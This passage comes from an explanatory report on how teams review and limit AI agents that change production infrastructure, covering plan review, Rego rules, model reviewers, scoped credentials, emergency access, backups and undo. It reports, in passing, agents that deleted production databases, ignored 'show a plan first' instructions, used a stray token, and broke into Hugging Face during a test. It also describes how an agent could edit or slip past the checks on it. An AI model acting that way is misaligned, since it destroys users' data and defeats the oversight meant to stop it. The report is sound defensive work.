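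A careful review of the encryption change would take longer. The reviewer has to notice the replacement, check what happens to the backups, and ask whether another team needs the database that night. If an average plan takes ten minutes to review, the reviewer finishes 48 on the first day and leaves 152 waiting. Keeping up would take more than four full-time reviewers. Some of the waiting plans would go stale and need a second review. Requiring two approvals per change, as Amazon reportedly did for its critical retail systems, would double the reviewing work.

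### What people do when there is too much to approve

The best-known figures on how often people approve agents' requests come from Anthropic's usage data. *Claude Code auto mode*, a post the company published in March 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Change advisory boards at British financial firms happened to approve the same share of major changes. Anthropic's figure is just as hard to interpret as theirs, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

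Another Anthropic post, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, is more informative because it tracks how behaviour changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code on a laptop, where most mistakes are easy to undo, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

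Experiments give some reasons to expect a reviewer with 2.4 minutes per plan to make mistakes, and one is speed. A 2006 study of code review at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software, found that reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour usually caught fewer defects per line than average. At that speed, a reviewer reads 18 lines in 2.4 minutes. The faster reviewers may sometimes have had cleaner code, so speed might not explain the whole difference.

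Rare problems are also easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much like airport baggage screeners. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The FCA found a failure rate of 1.6%. If the same share of the agents' 200 daily plans is harmful, about three harmful plans arrive each day, and a 30% miss rate would let through about one of them. This is only a rough guide, because reading a plan is a different task from searching an image.

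Reviewers may also trust a bad plan because it looks plausible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 study by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and some participants could change the plan or step in along the way. This worked well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out, but participants too easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible. They weren't engineers reviewing infrastructure, and an expert would probably catch more, but the shop's encryption line is plausible enough that an expert could miss it too.

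### Do teams that use more AI have more failed changes?

If AI produces changes faster than teams can check them, delivery should become less stable. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found this pattern in a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, meaning more changes reached production or reached it sooner. It was also associated with more instability, which DORA measures by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share made only because something broke.

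Both figures are shares of changes, so the number of failures grows further when throughput also rises. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 150 and its failure rate rises from 4% to 6%, neither increase looks dramatic by itself, but its failures go from 4 a month to 9.

In DORA's 2024 survey, AI use was associated with lower stability and lower throughput. A year later, it was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. DORA interprets this to mean that teams have adapted for speed but their underlying systems can't yet manage it safely. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI often reduces stability "if your foundation isn't solid".

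The survey can't establish that overloaded reviewers caused the instability. Respondents rated their own teams, and the teams that adopted AI fastest might have been taking more risks already. The responses also predate most of the agents in this comparison. In mid-2025, a person using an AI assistant was much more common than ten agents changing production in parallel.

### November 2026: patching under pressure

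In November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within days of each other, and officials linked some of the outages to hurried security patches. AI models had made software flaws much faster to find, and because attackers had similar models, leaving a known flaw unpatched had become more dangerous.

Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in working on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

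The evidence that patches were to blame differs from one outage to the next.

| Outage | Explanation from the organisation or officials | Evidence of a link to security patches |
|---|---|---|
| US air traffic, 13 November | New fibre optic cables flooded an older system with data | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | A senator's spokesperson and unnamed sources |
| NSA's classified network, 17 November | Trouble during routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence and unnamed sources |
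| Bank of America, same week | Security patching prompted by AI | The bank's chief executive |

The link is strongest for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, whose internal network was disrupted for three days. In its own statement, the agency mentioned only "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*). But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patches to PHP, a widely used programming language, had "caused some of these systems to not come back up" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

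Explanations for the bank outages don't quite match. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026), JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system". The problem also caused delays at other banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the "banking outages". Three unnamed people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately given Congress a similar explanation, but Stanciuc's outlet had not verified that report. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later gave the most direct confirmation from a bank when he attributed recent glitches to real-time patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). These explanations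 could all be true, since a patch can introduce a bug or expose an old one.

Clayton told the House of Representatives that the outages were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated attack, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that each had a different cause.

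#### Was it a failure of implementation?

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that it was. In his view, an AI tool finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the repair will break, and the person approving the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Understanding is the one condition of the five that is not met here.

Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance disagreed. He told Forlini that staff can't fully test every update because there are too many and attackers can exploit known flaws. He compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

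Shah and Steinhauer agree that organisations installed patches without knowing enough about the effects, but disagree about whether they had a better option. The answer depends on how likely an attack was during the days a full test would have taken, which outsiders can't estimate for a particular bank. Across the industry, most flaws never become an emergency. Researchers had disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363 (about 1 in 73) were known to have been exploited, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Nobody can identify the dangerous ones perfectly in advance, but even a rough ranking would leave reviewers more time for each urgent patch.

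The NSA may have been less rushed than it first appears. It published an advisory recommending critical PHP patches on 21 October, nearly four weeks before its network failed, and it described the maintenance as scheduled. If the maintenance installed those patches, the NSA may have had time to test them, but a plan alone would have shown only a new version of PHP.

#### What remains unknown

Nobody has published what the approvers saw, how long they had, or whether they skipped their usual tests. The accounts also don't establish whether AI agents wrote or installed any of the patches. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

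Matishak (2026) writes in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was not even known whether a person or an AI had discovered the PHP vulnerability. In October, however, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that researchers had found two critical PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The NSA may have been patching those two flaws or different ones.

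The events of November are therefore good evidence that AI can overload the people who manage changes even if no agent touches production. They are weaker evidence about how reviewers fail, because the reviews are still secret. Organisations also installed many patches that month without reported trouble, and we can't tell from the outages what share went wrong.

### Rules that check every plan

One way to relieve the reviewer is policy as code, in which a program checks each plan against written rules. Terraform can convert a saved plan into JSON, a structured text format, with the command `terraform show -json tfplan`. For the agent's encryption change, the part about the database looks like this in shortened form:

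```
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": { "actions": ["delete", "create"] }
}
```

Open Policy Agent, a free program for checking such data, uses a language called Rego. This rule refuses any plan that deletes a database:

```
package shop

databases := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_rds_cluster",
              "aws_dynamodb_table"}

deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.resource_changes
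  rc.type in databases
  "delete" in rc.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [rc.address])
}
```

The program checks each planned change and adds a message if the resource's type is on the list of databases and its actions include a deletion. For the encryption change, the message is "aws_db_instance.orders would be deleted", and the pipeline stops. The check takes a moment and applies the same rule to the agent's 200th plan of the day as to its first.

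The next table applies the rule to other changes at the shop.

| Change | Planned actions for `orders` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the encryption line | Delete, create | Blocked |
| Rename the block without declaring a move | Delete | Blocked |
| Rename the block and declare the move | None | Allowed |
| Encrypt the database by restoring it from a copy | Delete, create | Blocked, though the orders would survive |
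| Stop keeping automatic backups | Update | Allowed |

The fourth row is a false alarm because the flagged plan follows the safe procedure from the GOV.UK playbook. The team therefore needs a way for a named person to grant an exception for a single plan. If the agent can grant the exception, it can bypass the rule.

The last row is the harmful change that gets through. Suppose someone asks an agent to reduce the shop's storage bill, and the agent sets `backup_retention_period` to 0. The plan shows one in-place change and nothing to destroy. But at zero, Amazon turns off automatic backups and deletes the existing ones. The shop keeps running, and nobody notices the loss until they need a backup.

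If the team adds a second rule to check the retention period, it is safer to require the plan to state at least seven days and to refuse everything else than to refuse only a period of 0. When the period is unknown until the apply, Terraform leaves it out of the planned settings. Rego then has nothing to compare with 0, so a rule that refuses only 0 produces no message and the plan passes. Cloudflare's clean-up job had the same kind of mistake, where a missing value removed a restriction.

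Whether a rule works also depends on where it runs. The deletion rule would have stopped the `terraform destroy` command at DataTalks.Club if Grigorev's agent had been able to reach production only through a pipeline that checked plans. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where there was no plan to check. The rules should also be stored where the agent can't edit them. Otherwise, it could remove a rule in the same pull request as the change the rule would block.

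A rule catches only what its author thought of, and a large cloud has a great many dangerous settings. The backup change would look wrong to almost anyone who read it alongside the request, because saving money on storage doesn't usually mean giving up every backup. A language model can use the request as context when judging the change, but a Rego rule can't.

### Asking a second model

A model reviewer can check whether the original request, the edit to the files and the plan fit together. It could also search the company's code for other programs that the change might affect. It can review 200 plans without fatigue, but it is hard to know how often it is wrong.

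Anthropic has published error rates for a related system, Claude Code's auto mode. Introduced in March 2026, auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that decides whether to allow each action. That model sees what the user asked for and the commands the agent proposes. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action.

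The company measured two kinds of mistake:

| Test | Number of cases | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by users' agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out of the company | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The second row is the closest to an infrastructure agent's mistakes, since such cases have included an attempt to run migrations on a production database. But 17% of 52 is only nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its current models are probably better. If the same rates applied to the shop's 200 daily plans, about three of them harmful, the reviewer would wrongly block about one good plan a day and let through one harmful plan every two days. That would be better than a rushed person who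 misses one a day, but Anthropic cautions that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A model may also answer differently when it reads the same plan twice, even if developers turn off the deliberate randomness in its output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to an open model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processed requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changed the arithmetic. The post describes a fix that makes the model somewhat slower. The answers differed mostly in wording, which needn't change the verdict, but approval of a borderline plan could depend on how busy the server was.

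Shared mistakes are harder to fix. An author and a reviewer built on the same model may both wrongly believe that Amazon can encrypt an existing database in place. Using a model from another company only partly solves this. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

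Giving the reviewer facts instead of relying on its memory reduces this danger. The words "forces replacement" in a plan come from the plugin, so a reviewer that reads them doesn't need to know Amazon's encryption rules. Test results and the cloud's live settings help for the same reason.

#### Scoring risk instead of giving a verdict

A model can also rank changes so that people read the riskiest ones first, as Meta does for its own software. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Rui Abreu, Vijayaraghavan Murali and colleagues trained a simple statistical model and language models on past code changes. They then compared how many of the changes that caused severe incidents each model ranked in its riskiest group.

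The table applies their results to the shop's 200 daily plans and one reviewer. The last two columns give the share of incident-causing changes that the reviewer would read.

| Plans that go to a person | Time for each | Simple model | Best language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | 48 minutes | 19% | 26% |
| 20 (10%) | 24 minutes | 28% | 42% |
| 100 (50%) | 4.8 minutes | 85% | 89% |

Scoring is clearly better than choosing plans at random, since a random 10% of changes would contain about 10% of the harmful ones. But even with the better models, a reviewer who spends 24 minutes per plan would not see more than half of the changes that go on to cause severe incidents. To see nearly nine tenths of them, the reviewer would have to go back to spending under five minutes per plan. The models are from 2024 and scored code at Meta, not Terraform plans, so a team would have to measure this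 trade-off on its own changes.

A risk score can also go wrong in the way that Rogers's did, if it gives an agent too much credit for earlier successes.

### Dividing the work

These strengths and weaknesses suggest checking every plan against rules first, having a model review the plans that pass, and having people review any that the rules or the model stop.

| Part | Job | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
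|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Block a short list of disastrous actions | Certain to work on any plan that matches the rule | Nobody has written a rule for the backup change |
| Models | Compare the request with the plan, and rank plans by risk | Anthropic's and Meta's tests on their own systems | Missed cases, and errors shared with the author |
| People | Decide on exceptions and on plans that need knowledge of the business | Surveys that favour reviewers who know the system | Too little time, and rare problems are easy to miss |

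The model should be able to stop a plan or pass it to a person, but not override a rule. Otherwise a persuasive request could lead it to permit a deletion. People handle exceptions, decide which actions belong on the list, and can often turn what they learn from a failure into a new rule.

Some direct evidence supports combining people with models. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, tested models that criticise code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. No comparable published experiment covers infrastructure plans, so the three-part arrangement is reasonable but untested as a whole.

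Suppose the rules and the model together send 20 of the shop's 200 daily plans to the reviewer. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the plans that passed, perhaps ten a day, because that is the only way to learn how many harmful plans the automatic checks miss. With 30 plans to read in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 16 minutes for each. After 20 working days, the sample contains 200 plans. If 1% of the passed plans are harmful, the sample will include two of them on average, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely.

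Giving the reviewer a few harmful test plans that the pipeline can't apply would also make problems less rare. In a 2007 follow-up to the baggage experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people notice rare targets afterwards.

If reviewers still receive more plans than they can read carefully, the team should make the agents wait. A limit of 30 plans a day, for example, would force someone to choose which changes matter most. The limit would delay some useful work, and delaying an urgent security patch can be harmful, so the team needs to decide in advance which changes can go to the front of the queue.

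## What protects production when review is skipped or wrong?

Some harmful changes will get through even careful review by rules, models and people, and review can't help if an agent can change production without a plan. Permissions can stop an agent from skipping review. Teams also need ways to limit and repair the damage from harmful changes that are approved.

### Making the plan a technical limit

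"Always show a plan first" is only an instruction, and Replit's agent ignored one much like it. It becomes a technical limit when the agent's account has no permission to change production and only a separate pipeline account does. For the shop, the permissions might look like this:

| Account | Can | Can't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read the files, edit a copy, open a pull request, ask for a plan | Merge the edit, confirm an apply, change live resources |
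| Plan job | Read the state file and live settings | Change live resources |
| Apply job | Carry out an approved plan on the shop's resources | Reach other projects or the backups |
| Reviewer | Merge an edit and confirm its apply | Approve their own edits |

If the agent tries to delete the database with a direct API call, Amazon rejects the call. The agent can still propose the deletion, but only in a plan that someone else has to approve.

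The apply job's credentials need protection too, because an agent that obtained them could skip the plan. PocketOS's agent found a powerful, long-lasting token in an unrelated file. In a post on AI-written infrastructure, HashiCorp recommends temporary credentials, which a job gets through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard way for one service to prove its identity to another. On Amazon's cloud, this works in four steps:

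1. After a person confirms the apply, HCP Terraform creates a signed token that names the project, the workspace and the phase of the run.
2. AWS checks the signature, then compares the token with the conditions attached to a role, which is a set of permissions.
3. If they match, AWS gives the job temporary credentials for that role.
4. Terraform makes the changes, and the credentials end with the run.

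The condition on the role that can change the shop might be:

```
"StringEquals": {
  "app.terraform.io:sub":
    "organization:shop:project:web:workspace:production:run_phase:apply"
}
```

A plan job's token ends in `run_phase:plan`, so the job can't assume this AWS role. HashiCorp also suggests a separate cloud account for each project. That way, an agent working on the website can't create or delete anything in the payments account, even if every other check fails.

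This arrangement fails if the agent can merge its own pull request or edit the pipeline's instructions. The plan job needs read-only credentials, because making a plan can run code the agent wrote. An agent that runs on an engineer's laptop may be able to use every account the engineer is logged in to.

### What four products enforce

Products differ in how much of this protection they include. The table compares HCP Terraform with three agents: AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent, which investigate and repair incidents, and Pulumi Neo, which does general infrastructure work.

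| Product | Whose permissions it uses | Approval by default | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP Terraform | Credentials that the team sets up for its runs | A person confirms each apply | Allowed if the plan passes the team's rules |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Temporary credentials for one approved operation | A person approves every change | Refused, even with approval |
| Azure SRE Agent | Its own, which start as read-only | Depends on how the task starts | Blocked |
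| Pulumi Neo | The user's | A person approves previews, applies and pull requests | Allowed if the user has permission |

HCP Terraform comes closest to the arrangement at the shop, because every change made through it has a plan. But a team has to write the mandatory rules, create a limited identity for the agent and divide its infrastructure into projects. HashiCorp, which sells the product, acknowledges that it is "only as strong as the boundaries teams configure". An agent can't override a mandatory rule unless someone has given it permission to manage or override rules.

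AWS DevOps Agent had read-only access until 25 August 2026, when AWS let it make changes. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes the safeguards. A team must give the agent a role for making changes and then turn the feature on. AWS's ready-made role covers almost everything except accounts, identities and credentials. But when a person approves an operation, AWS issues credentials that work only for that operation and the resources it affects. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains.

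The list of allowed operations can block useful repairs as well as harmful changes. Takayama tried the agent on two broken demonstration systems. In one, it found a missing firewall rule but couldn't restore it because that operation wasn't on the list. In the other, it found a missing network route and, after Takayama pressed "Approve", added the route, which fixed the application.

An agent's default review setting can change within months. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* listed "Review" as the default for Azure SRE Agent's incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a type of incident. In Review mode, the agent asks before changing Azure infrastructure. By June, Microsoft had changed the default to "Autonomous", in which the agent acts first and reports afterwards. Microsoft still recommended Review for production incidents.

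The agent starts with read-only permissions, which limits the effect of that default. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a team has to grant it write access, and the agent respects locks that people place on resources. But if a team grants write access to production and creates a response plan without changing the mode, the agent can act without asking.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the types of repair the team consistently approves. This may not be long enough. If 5% of an agent's proposals were harmful, the agent would still have about a 21% chance of making 30 harmless ones in a row.

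Pulumi Neo has no identity of its own. By default it has the permissions of the user who started the task, including administrator permissions if that user is an administrator. Pulumi's *Neo's permissions model* warns that the "read-only" setting applies to Pulumi's own service. It instructs Neo not to modify anything, but doesn't technically stop it from reaching the user's cloud accounts. By default, scheduled tasks run in read-only mode without asking for approval, so a team that relies on this setting may have less protection than it expects.

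Pulumi advises teams to use permissions to limit what Neo can do, because Neo doesn't ask before each step of an investigation. Teams can also create their own agents and assign each one a role instead of giving it a person's full access.

Neo also has a plan mode, but approving its plan is different from approving a Terraform plan. According to Pulumi's *Work with tasks*, the user approves the agent's approach, and the usual approval mode then applies to individual actions. In Auto mode, Neo would not ask for any further approval.

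The AWS and Azure agents can repair a live system directly, so the person approving a repair may never see a Terraform plan. If Terraform's files list the network's routes, a route that the AWS agent adds is drift, and the next apply could remove it. But an approval request can be easier to read than a plan. In Microsoft's example, the agent proposes to restart an application and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. A Terraform plan wouldn't show that downtime, though the reviewer has to trust the agent's estimate.

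### When waiting for approval makes things worse

Suppose the shop fails at 3 am. An engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and approve a repair, while an agent could make the same repair in two, so each correct repair by the agent saves 18 minutes. If a wrong repair makes the outage three hours longer, letting the agent act saves time on average only if it is wrong less than about 9% of the time. If the team can undo a wrong repair so that it adds only six minutes, letting the agent act saves time on average as long as it is wrong less than 75% of the time.

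The average is a poor guide when a mistake is permanent. Saving 18 minutes a hundred times wouldn't make up for losing every customer's orders once. The case for acting without approval is therefore much stronger for restarting a server than for changing a database.

Boris Tane, who has founded a company to put agents on call, thinks agents should respond to incidents before developers do, though he expects that most teams won't adopt this. In his proposal, quoted in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), an agent makes the repairs it can and pages a person only for something "genuinely novel". By then, it would already have collected the evidence.

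Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, agrees that agents will fix many incidents. His objection is about the incidents they can't fix. The complexity that lets an agent handle a wide range of problems also makes its behaviour hard to predict. He argues that unexpected behaviour in complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, and cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

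He fears an incident in which an agent tries several repairs and makes the problem worse before anyone knows about it. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and whatever the agent was still doing. They might even have to fight the agent for control of the system.

Hochstein also points to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He was struck that they pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would, and he doubts that better models will be easier to predict. The incident shows that agents can behave unexpectedly, but those agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would do something similar while repairing a server.

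The disagreement is over whether an agent can tell when it should stop. Companies already use agents as first responders, but their published figures don't show whether agents can do this. Microsoft reports that it has deployed more than 1,300 of its Azure agents internally and that they have mitigated more than 35,000 incidents, but it doesn't say how many they made worse. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using Claude as the first responder when the company's build and deployment systems fail. Mistakes there may be easier to contain than in a customer database.

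A team can also set limits that don't depend on the agent's judgment. LeadDev recommends starting with repetitive incidents, such as a full disk, and alerting a person as soon as the agent's first repair fails. PagerDuty, which sells incident management software, lets its agent run repairs that people have approved in advance. Engineers need a switch that immediately removes the agent's write access and must work even if the rest of the system fails.

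Such a rule would address much of Hochstein's scenario, because people would arrive after one failed repair instead of many. But the agent could still misjudge whether its repair had worked. A separate test, such as placing a trial order, would give better evidence than the agent's own report.

### Emergency access with review afterwards

Some emergencies need a change that nobody approved in advance. Many organisations handle these with emergency access, often under the name "break glass". At the shop it could work as follows:

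1. The engineer or agent requests an emergency role, giving the incident and the resources involved.
2. The system grants the role for an hour and alerts the rest of the team. The role can restart and resize servers but can't delete data or reach the backups.
3. The system records every API call. It also pauses automatic drift correction for the affected resources.
4. The access ends automatically. The next working day, a colleague reads the record and decides whether to keep each change, and the team updates the files to match.

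Azure SRE Agent offers an even narrower form. If the agent lacks a permission, an administrator can let it use the administrator's own permissions for one operation. Microsoft says the agent then returns to its usual identity. An administrator must still be available to do this. In slides for a reliability engineering conference, Papapanagiotou (2025) sets a stricter rule for an on-call agent, requiring a preview, a reason, a ticket link and a person's confirmation for every change.

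Reviewing an emergency change afterwards can correct the files and catch misuse, but it can't prevent the original harm. It also fails if emergency access becomes the easiest way to make ordinary changes. A team can watch for this by tracking the share of changes that use the emergency role. If that share keeps rising, the normal review may be too slow.

### Staged rollout

The remaining safeguards deal with changes that pass every check and are still harmful. In a staged rollout, a team applies a change to a small part of the system, watches it, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If the shop had 100 web servers, the pipeline could change one, wait half an hour, then change ten more. A setting that crashed any server it was applied to would affect about 1% of customers at first.

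A Terraform apply carries out the whole plan as fast as the dependencies allow, so to roll out a change in stages, the team has to divide the servers into groups and apply each group separately.

The speed of the change made a large difference in two of the outages described earlier. Cloudflare's clean-up job deleted prefixes slowly enough for an engineer to stop it after it had deleted a quarter of them, while Google's faulty policy reached every region within seconds.

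The trial has to include the conditions that cause the failure. Google's region-by-region release of the flawed code didn't include them. The trial also has to be large enough. If a change breaks one request in 1,000, a trial with 500 requests has a 39% chance of producing at least one failure. With 5,000 requests, the chance is over 99%.

A single database is harder to protect this way, because the team can't try a change on 1% of it first. The team can instead restore a recent backup as a temporary copy and apply the change there before touching production. For the encryption line, the result would be a new database with no orders, which would be hard to miss if the test counted the orders.

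### Deletion protection

Deletion protection makes the provider refuse to delete a resource. When the `deletion_protection` setting is on for one of Amazon's managed databases, Amazon rejects the deletion even if the plan is valid and a person has approved it. Grigorev turned the setting on after an agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database.

Terraform has its own setting, `prevent_destroy`, which stops any plan that would destroy the resource it is set on. A setting of this kind stopped the forum user's encryption edit from destroying a running database. But `prevent_destroy` is part of the resource's block in the configuration files, so an agent that removes the whole block also removes the protection.

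Amazon's setting survives that mistake because it is stored with the live database. However, anyone who can modify the database can usually turn the setting off and then delete it. The team can close this gap by denying the apply job permission to delete databases at all:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["rds:DeleteDBInstance", "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

On AWS, an explicit denial like this overrides any permission that allows the action. When the team does want to delete a database, a named person uses a separate role. For its DevOps Agent, AWS similarly tells operators to make deletions themselves with their own credentials.

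Deletion protection only prevents the resource itself from being deleted. An agent could still empty the `orders` table in a protected database or turn off its automatic backups.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the provider takes a resource out of use but keeps the data for a set period. Amazon, for example, waits at least seven days before deleting an encryption key, because without the key customers can't read anything they encrypted with it.

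A deletion delay has to apply to every way of deleting something, including the ones that only programs use. Railway's delay didn't cover the API when PocketOS lost its data.

Someone also has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 6 pm on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 pm on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. The delay doesn't keep the service running, so an online shop would stop taking orders as soon as its database went offline. It also doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites instead of deleting.

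### Backups under another identity

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent can't delete the backup. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the backups the owners relied on disappeared with the production data. The shop could keep its backups in a separate cloud account. The production account could add new copies there but not change or delete old ones, and nobody working on the shop day to day would have credentials for the backup account.

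*GoEX* (2024), an early research proposal, suggested a similar safeguard inside the software that runs the agent. When a service such as Gmail doesn't allow an action to be undone, the software would copy the data before deleting it. This is useful for small items such as emails, but copying a large database before each risky command could take hours.

A backup doesn't contain anything that happened after the team made it. If the shop takes 40 orders an hour and makes a backup every six hours, a deletion loses 120 orders on average and up to 240. More frequent backups reduce the loss. The team also needs to keep each backup for longer than it might take to notice a problem. If an agent corrupts the product prices, nobody notices for ten days, and the team keeps only the last seven daily backups, all seven will contain the wrong prices.

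### Undo

Restoring the old files reverses an edit but doesn't always reverse its effects.

| Approved mistake | What reversing the edit does | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Making the web server too small | Makes it large again | Sales lost in the meantime |
| Opening the database to the internet | Closes it | Data that someone has already copied |
| Turning off automatic backups | Starts new backups | The old backups |
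| Adding the encryption line | Replaces the database again | The original orders |

The last row is the worst case because changing the encryption setting in either direction forces the database to be replaced, so undoing the edit would also delete the new database and any orders customers had placed since the mistake.

#### An agent that undoes its own repairs

Researchers have built agents that can reverse their own changes. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system that finds and repairs faults in a cloud application:

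1. Agents with read-only access detect the fault and look for its cause.
2. Before a repair, the system records the current state and calculates how severe the problem is.
3. A repair agent runs up to 20 commands. No other STRATUS agent can make changes during this time.
4. The system calculates the severity again. If it has risen, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.
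5. If the repair didn't work, the repair agent tries another one, up to nine more times.

The severity score is *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*, where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* is the number of broken service commitments, *L* is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights reflect how much each matters. If every undo works perfectly and nothing else changes the system, no repair can leave the score higher than it was at the start.

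The team tested STRATUS on 13 repair tasks from AIOpsLab, the benchmark the RIVA team also used. STRATUS ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Version | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying barely helped unless the system first undid the failed repair. The researchers explain that failed repairs left the application in a worse state, which made later repairs less likely to work. This is close to what Hochstein fears, and it suggests that being able to undo repairs would help. But 13 tasks is a small sample, and a current agent would probably get more repairs right the first time.

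STRATUS also solved half of the 18 repair tasks in another benchmark, ITBench. However, in eight of the tasks, the agent cleared the artificial faults by restarting the affected programs, and the researchers acknowledge that this might not work on real faults.

The guarantee is also limited because it compares severity only before and after each repair, not during it. In one of the paper's examples, a bad update raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15, and customers would experience the worse outage in between.

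The score can also miss lost data. A repair could empty the `orders` table and still leave the servers healthy and every alert clear. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it recognises as irreversible or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. The researchers acknowledge that their rules may not recognise every destructive command. Because the lock in the third step covers only STRATUS's own agents, an undo could also overwrite a repair that an engineer was making at the same time.

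#### When the agent doesn't know what happened

Undoing a change is much harder when the agent isn't sure whether the change took effect. Suppose it asks Amazon for a second web server, and Amazon creates the server, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error, and if it asks again, the shop may end up with three servers.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested how agents handle a lost confirmation on 12 tasks, including payments, database changes and cloud operations. Each test had two runs with the same settings. In one run everything worked, and in the other the service made the change but its confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In tests where they completed the normal run, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When agents simply tried again, they duplicated a change in 53.3% of the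 runs.

The main experiment used two small open models, so its exact rates don't apply to the best current agents. But Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ordinary success and recovery in newer commercial models.

The most reliable remedy was an idempotency key, a unique label the agent attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. On the three tasks where the service supported these keys, agents recovered every time without duplicating anything. The keys gave no such protection where the service ignored them. A team therefore needs to know how a service treats repeated requests before letting an agent retry a command.

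#### Holding changes back until they are safe

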